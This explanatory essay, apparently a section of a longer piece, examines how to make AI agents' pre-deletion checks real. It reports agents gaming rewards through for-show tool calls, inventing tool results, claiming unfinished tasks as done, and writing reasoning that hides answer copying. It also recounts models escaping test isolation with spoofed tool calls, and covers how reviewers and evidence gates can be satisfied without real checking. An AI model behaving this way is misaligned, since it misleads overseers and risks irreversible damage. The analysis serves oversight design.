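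None of these accounts requires an intent to deceive. Goodhart's applies best to model training, and Meyer and Rowan's to the companies that deploy agents, since an agent has no reputation with outsiders to protect. The accounts also suggest different fixes: making the check easy enough that nobody wants to avoid it, inspecting the volume instead of the paperwork, and keeping the count of checks out of the reward.

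### Tools used for show

Models learn to use tools in whatever way the reward favors. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that answers scientific questions about images and can call tools to crop them. An early reward gave a perfect tool score to any attempt that made no calls. Calling a tool also added a step that could go wrong, so the model learned never to call one. The developers then gave a full bonus for making at least one call and no bonus otherwise. The model kept using its tools, but the bonus is the same whether or not the crop is useful.

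OpenAI found the opposite fault in a released model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 learned to "invoke search superficially as if it were a calculator". It used its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for information. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this calculator hacking, classes it as reward hacking (earning reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage), and reports that it was the most common misaligned behavior in GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it as using the calculator "to Avoid Citations", which suggests that doing a sum let the model avoid citing a source. A harness that required one browser call before an answer would have counted the sum as meeting that requirement.

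A designer can pay for more than the call. *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small models to reason with a calculator, scores tool use in one of two ways, depending on whether a worked solution to the problem needs the calculator:

needed: reward = 0.2 × (made a call) + 0.2 × (calls have results) + 0.6 × (consistent with the calculator)

not needed: reward = 1 − 0.2 × (made a call)

An empty calculator call earns at most 0.4 when the tool is needed and loses 0.2 when it isn't, so calling it for show is a poor strategy. But an irrelevant sum, correctly calculated, would still seem to earn full marks. The scoring also depends on a worked solution that shows whether the tool was needed, and nobody has one for a live deletion.

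*Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls the general problem "tool-call hacking". A research agent earns its reward by making well-formed calls and reaching the right answer, without relying on anything the calls returned. This can easily happen when the model already knows the answer. The paper proposes labeling each piece of retrieved evidence and tying the reward to the use of particular pieces. That requirement is harder to satisfy than a rule that counts calls, though a model could presumably learn to cite labels without using the evidence.

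There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning (training by reward) causes models to exploit loopholes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tool-use tasks. R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, exploited loopholes substantially more often. Goodhart's law predicts this result, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

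### Claimed checks and decorative reasoning

An agent can also skip the check and claim to have done it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often this happens in ordinary use of ChatGPT. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, read a large sample of real conversations and labeled the last reply in each. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

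| Behavior | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Misstating a tool's output or inventing a result | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of finishing | 45.0 | 17.6 |

GPT-5.4 therefore misreported its tools about once in every 480 replies. The rate must be higher among replies that used a tool, since many conversations involve none. The sample left out OpenAI's coding agent and companies' own software, where most irreversible actions would take place, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would falsely claim to have run a check before deleting something. But they show that a new release can triple the rate of one kind of false report while reducing another kind of empty compliance. An organization that had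 tested its agent's honesty with GPT-5.2 would have needed to test it again after switching to GPT-5.4.

Testing before release doesn't always catch the change. Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations with GPT-5.4 before examining its real traffic, and predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 21 times as high. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the replay and the live system.

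False reports may be more common when agents are under pressure. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal security tests and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), an independent review found "tool-call spoofing" in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Those agents faced tasks that looked impossible, so the figure is weak evidence about routine work.

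Requiring the agent to write down its reasoning doesn't solve this, because the reasoning may have nothing to do with the decision. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on mathematics problems with the answer hidden in the prompt. The model learned to copy the answer while writing out steps that concealed the copying. When the researchers removed the hidden answer or replaced it with a wrong one, the model failed, which exposed the copying. They set out to produce a cheating model, so the result doesn't show how common such reasoning is. But any check can be tested the same way, by changing a piece of information to see whether the decision changes.

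A model may also cite evidence that had no effect on its answer. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.4, the model's reasoning often mentioned a planted hint and appeared to use it, yet the grader judged that the hint had not affected the final answer. OpenAI suspects that the grader missed subtle effects, but could not rule out that the model overstated its use of the hint. So when an agent writes that it is deleting a volume because the inventory lists it as unused, the inventory may have determined the decision or had no effect on it.

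### People who approve everything

Many companies rely on a person to catch what the agent missed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 per cent of prompts, while a reviewer who rejects three in 100 at random will approve 97 per cent. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they can be critical when they have something substantial to read, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists files.

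Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no data of their own to lose. A developer might check a command more carefully if it targeted the company's database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting the automated reviewer that replaces the prompts. Even so, real users would have to be several times as attentive as the testers for approval to be a reliable safeguard.

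Users also switch the prompts off. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions, and 62 per cent of users had ever used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan described. The company can say that its agents need approval to act, while the developers have turned off prompts that ask for it.

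### Evidence that satisfies a gate

If an agent's word and a person's click are both weak, a gate can demand evidence. Whether this helps depends on what the gate accepts. Lupascu and Lupascu (2026), in *ElephantBroker*, describe a memory system for agents that attaches a status to each claim:

- **Unverified.** Nobody has attached any evidence.
- **Self-supported.** Some evidence is attached, such as a reference to another fact in the agent's memory.
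- **Tool-supported.** The output of a tool confirms the claim.
- **Supervisor-verified.** A person has signed it off.

The system can also hold written procedures in which some steps require proof. A procedure is complete only when each required proof has a matching claim with the right type of evidence and a status of at least "self-supported". A pointer to a passage in a document is one accepted type of evidence.

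Suppose the procedure for deleting a volume requires such a pointer to show that the volume is unused. An agent could cite a line in last year's inventory. That is the right type of evidence, so the claim would count as self-supported and the step as complete, even though the inventory may be out of date. The procedure's author could prevent this by requiring a human sign-off, which is another accepted type of evidence, or by raising the minimum status to tool-supported.

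When the system chooses which facts to show the agent, it multiplies its confidence in each fact by 1.0 if a supervisor verified it, 0.9 if a tool supports it, 0.7 if it is self-supported and 0.5 if it is unverified. If nobody has recorded a claim about the fact, the multiplier is 0.8. As a side effect, a fact gets less weight when someone records a claim about it with weak evidence than when nobody records one at all. Lupascu and Lupascu report more than 2,200 software tests, which show that the components work as designed but don't show whether agents using them make fewer false claims.

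Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose much stronger evidence. Software around the agent records each session, including the prompts, tool calls and results. When the work is finished, the software signs a statement that identifies the logs by their digital fingerprints, so any later change to a log can be detected. The agent's tools can't access the logs or the signing key. A gate then blocks the agent's code from being merged or released if the statement is missing, its signature is invalid or a log doesn't match its fingerprint.

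This would catch an agent that falsely claimed to have run a query, provided the recorder captured the whole session, but not one that ran the query and ignored the result. As Kainan and Hershman point out, a valid signature shows who produced a record and that it is unchanged, but not that the record is complete or its claims true. Power described the same limit in auditing, where better records don't necessarily bring better knowledge of the work. Kainan and Hershman suggest having a language model read the logs and judge whether the agent followed the company's policies, which again relies on a reviewer that can make mistakes.

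On GitHub, where many companies store and review their code, a project can require certain checks to succeed before anyone merges a change. GitHub counts a check that reports "skipped" or "neutral" as having satisfied the requirement, so a change can be merged even if the check never ran. The evidence check therefore has to report a failure whenever it has nothing to verify.

Kainan and Hershman's proposal is a design that they don't report using. It would also act too late to stop a deletion. An agent that sends a delete request to a cloud provider does the damage during the session, before its code reaches the gates that control release. They list real-time blocking as future work.

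### Asking for a fact the agent can't guess

One way to improve the request to delete a volume is to replace its note, "Checked: not in use", with a specific fact, such as the time of the last write and the name of the program that made it. An agent can guess "not in use" and be right 98 per cent of the time, but it can't guess a time to the second. The same idea worked in Althoubi's tests on code edits, where outdated edits failed harmlessly if the agent had to quote the text it was replacing.

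That protection worked because software compared the quotation with the file. Without a comparison, an agent can invent a plausible time for the last write, as GPT-5.4 sometimes invents tool results. Even an agent that looks up the right time may copy it into the form without noticing that it was four minutes ago.

The company can avoid invented answers by having the harness or the cloud provider's server do the check instead of asking the agent. When the request arrives, the software looks up which service is attached to the volume and when the volume last received data. Anthropic has moved its automated reviewer in this direction. The reviewer now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work in Git, so it can tell what the command would destroy.

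The source can still be wrong or incomplete. A server that lists attached services will miss a backup program that connects for ten minutes every night. In the earlier calculation, a check that caught only 90 per cent of dangerous volumes gave no benefit to a well-informed agent. Some facts aren't recorded in any system, such as whether a colleague is keeping the volume for a lawsuit.

### Deciding in advance what would stop the deletion

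A finding is useful only if somebody acts on it, but agents in AgentAbstain often carried on after a tool result showed a problem. The company can prevent this by writing a rule, before anyone runs the query, that any attached service or any write in the past 30 days will block the deletion. The harness then applies the rule, so the agent cannot explain the result away.

Medical research offers evidence that commitments of this kind matter. Since 2000, researchers running large American trials have had to register their main outcome before they see the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 afterwards. A likely reason for the drop is that researchers could no longer choose the most flattering outcome after seeing the results, though other things changed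 in the same years.

When a stopping rule leaves room for interpretation, a reviewer can mistake a vague request for permission. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than the user wanted, and the reviewer let 17 per cent of the actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted what the company calls "approval-shaped evidence". For instance, it took a user's request to "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. A stricter rule would require the user to have named the destructive action and its target.

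The designer has to foresee the relevant findings, though, and a threshold can be too strict or too loose. A 30-day limit would block deleting a scratch disk that somebody used last week but allow deleting an archive nobody has touched for a year. The agent also shouldn't write its own stopping rule, because it could choose one its query will never trigger.

### Planting a false finding

If only 2 per cent of volumes are in use, the company rarely sees how its agents respond when a check finds one that is. It can learn faster by having the harness occasionally report that a billing service is attached to a volume when none is. The harness records whether the agent withdraws its request, and blocks the deletion either way until the harness has corrected the report. Sixty of these planted results would provide as much evidence as 3,000 ordinary requests.

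Airports already test human screeners this way. X-ray software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into a picture of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Airports do this because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

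In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies on a simulated baggage task, and most failed. A short burst of pictures with many targets and immediate feedback did work, and people then missed fewer targets even when these became rare again. People had missed more of the rare targets because they were less ready to say that a target was present, not because they were worse at telling targets from clutter. A remedy that makes people readier to report a target therefore also produces more false alarms. That is usually a good trade before a deletion, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

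These experiments apply more directly to human approvers than to agents. A planted command could keep a developer alert, and Anthropic's study in effect gave one to each of its 1,053 testers. A model becomes more vigilant after a drill only if its developer trains it on the results or the drill stays in its context. For agents, planted findings are mainly a way to measure whether findings affect decisions. If the developer trains the agent on them, Goodhart's law applies again, and the agent may learn to respond to whatever distinguishes planted findings from real ones.

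Agents may still recognize planted false results, but a single one in the middle of real work should be much harder to spot than an artificial test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from tests or real use, it identified at least 98.9 per cent of conventional test conversations as tests. It gave that label to only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of real ones with a regenerated final reply.

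Planting too many false findings would also make real ones less believable. If the harness plants a false finding in one request in ten and 2 per cent of volumes are really in use, about five in six findings that a volume is in use will be planted. A developer who learns this may start to dismiss such findings. A false finding that the harness fails to correct can mislead the agent for the rest of the session.

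### A reviewer with different information

The company could send the deletion request to a separate model. In the coding experiments, independent review raised agents' scores more, on average, than self-checking did. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It found that putting the explanations and outputs back made the reviewer worse at catching overreach.

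This kind of reviewer would have had a good chance of stopping the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic designed it to block, among other things, an agent that gets a login error and starts searching files for other credentials. It checks whether the user authorized the action, so the agent's belief that the volume belonged to staging would not have affected its decision.

The software reviewer blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the 1,053 planted commands that the paid testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. Two reviewers are much better than one only if they miss different things. The testers stopped just six of the 116 commands that the software missed, or 5 per cent, so combining the two would have raised the total only to 943.

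The reviewer missed 17 per cent of the real overreaches, a higher share than it missed of the planted commands. With only 52 cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The reviewer works in two steps. A fast filter answers yes or no, and a slower one reasons about whatever the first flags.

| | Dangerous actions missed | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
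| Fast filter, then reasoning | 17% | 0.4% |

The reasoning step dismisses nearly all of the fast filter's false alarms, which is useful when the reviewer checks every shell command, but it also dismisses some correct ones. For the few actions that are irreversible, a company would probably do better to skip that step and ask a person whenever the fast filter raises an alarm.

Withholding tool outputs also limits what the reviewer can check. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent submits a job number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. It can't tell whether a volume is in use either. The harness can solve this by giving the reviewer a few facts taken directly from the server, without passing on everything the agent has read.

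### Keeping the list short

Every extra question makes the others less likely to get attention. Waghmare and Sufi's approval rules stopped 22 per cent of calls in their tests. At that rate, an agent that makes 250 calls would send its user 55 prompts. By that point, Anthropic's testers were catching about 5 per cent of dangerous commands. If the harness asked only about irreversible calls, which Anthropic estimates at 0.8 per cent of all calls, the user would get two prompts. Agents don't tire as people do, but they also spend effort on questions that don't matter. In Ask2Decide, they learned about irrelevant "twin" facts nearly as often as about the important ones.

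For the deletion, a short list might contain two questions, both answered by the server: what is attached to the volume, and does a separate copy of its data exist? The second would have mattered at PocketOS, where the backups were on the volume the agent deleted. Two questions will also miss things, and after each new incident someone will want to add another. It is hard to tell which ones to drop, because a question that has never stopped a deletion may be useless or may guard against a loss that happens once in 50,000 requests, and the record of past checks looks the same either way. The company has to work out how much damage the loss would do and whether any other question would catch it.
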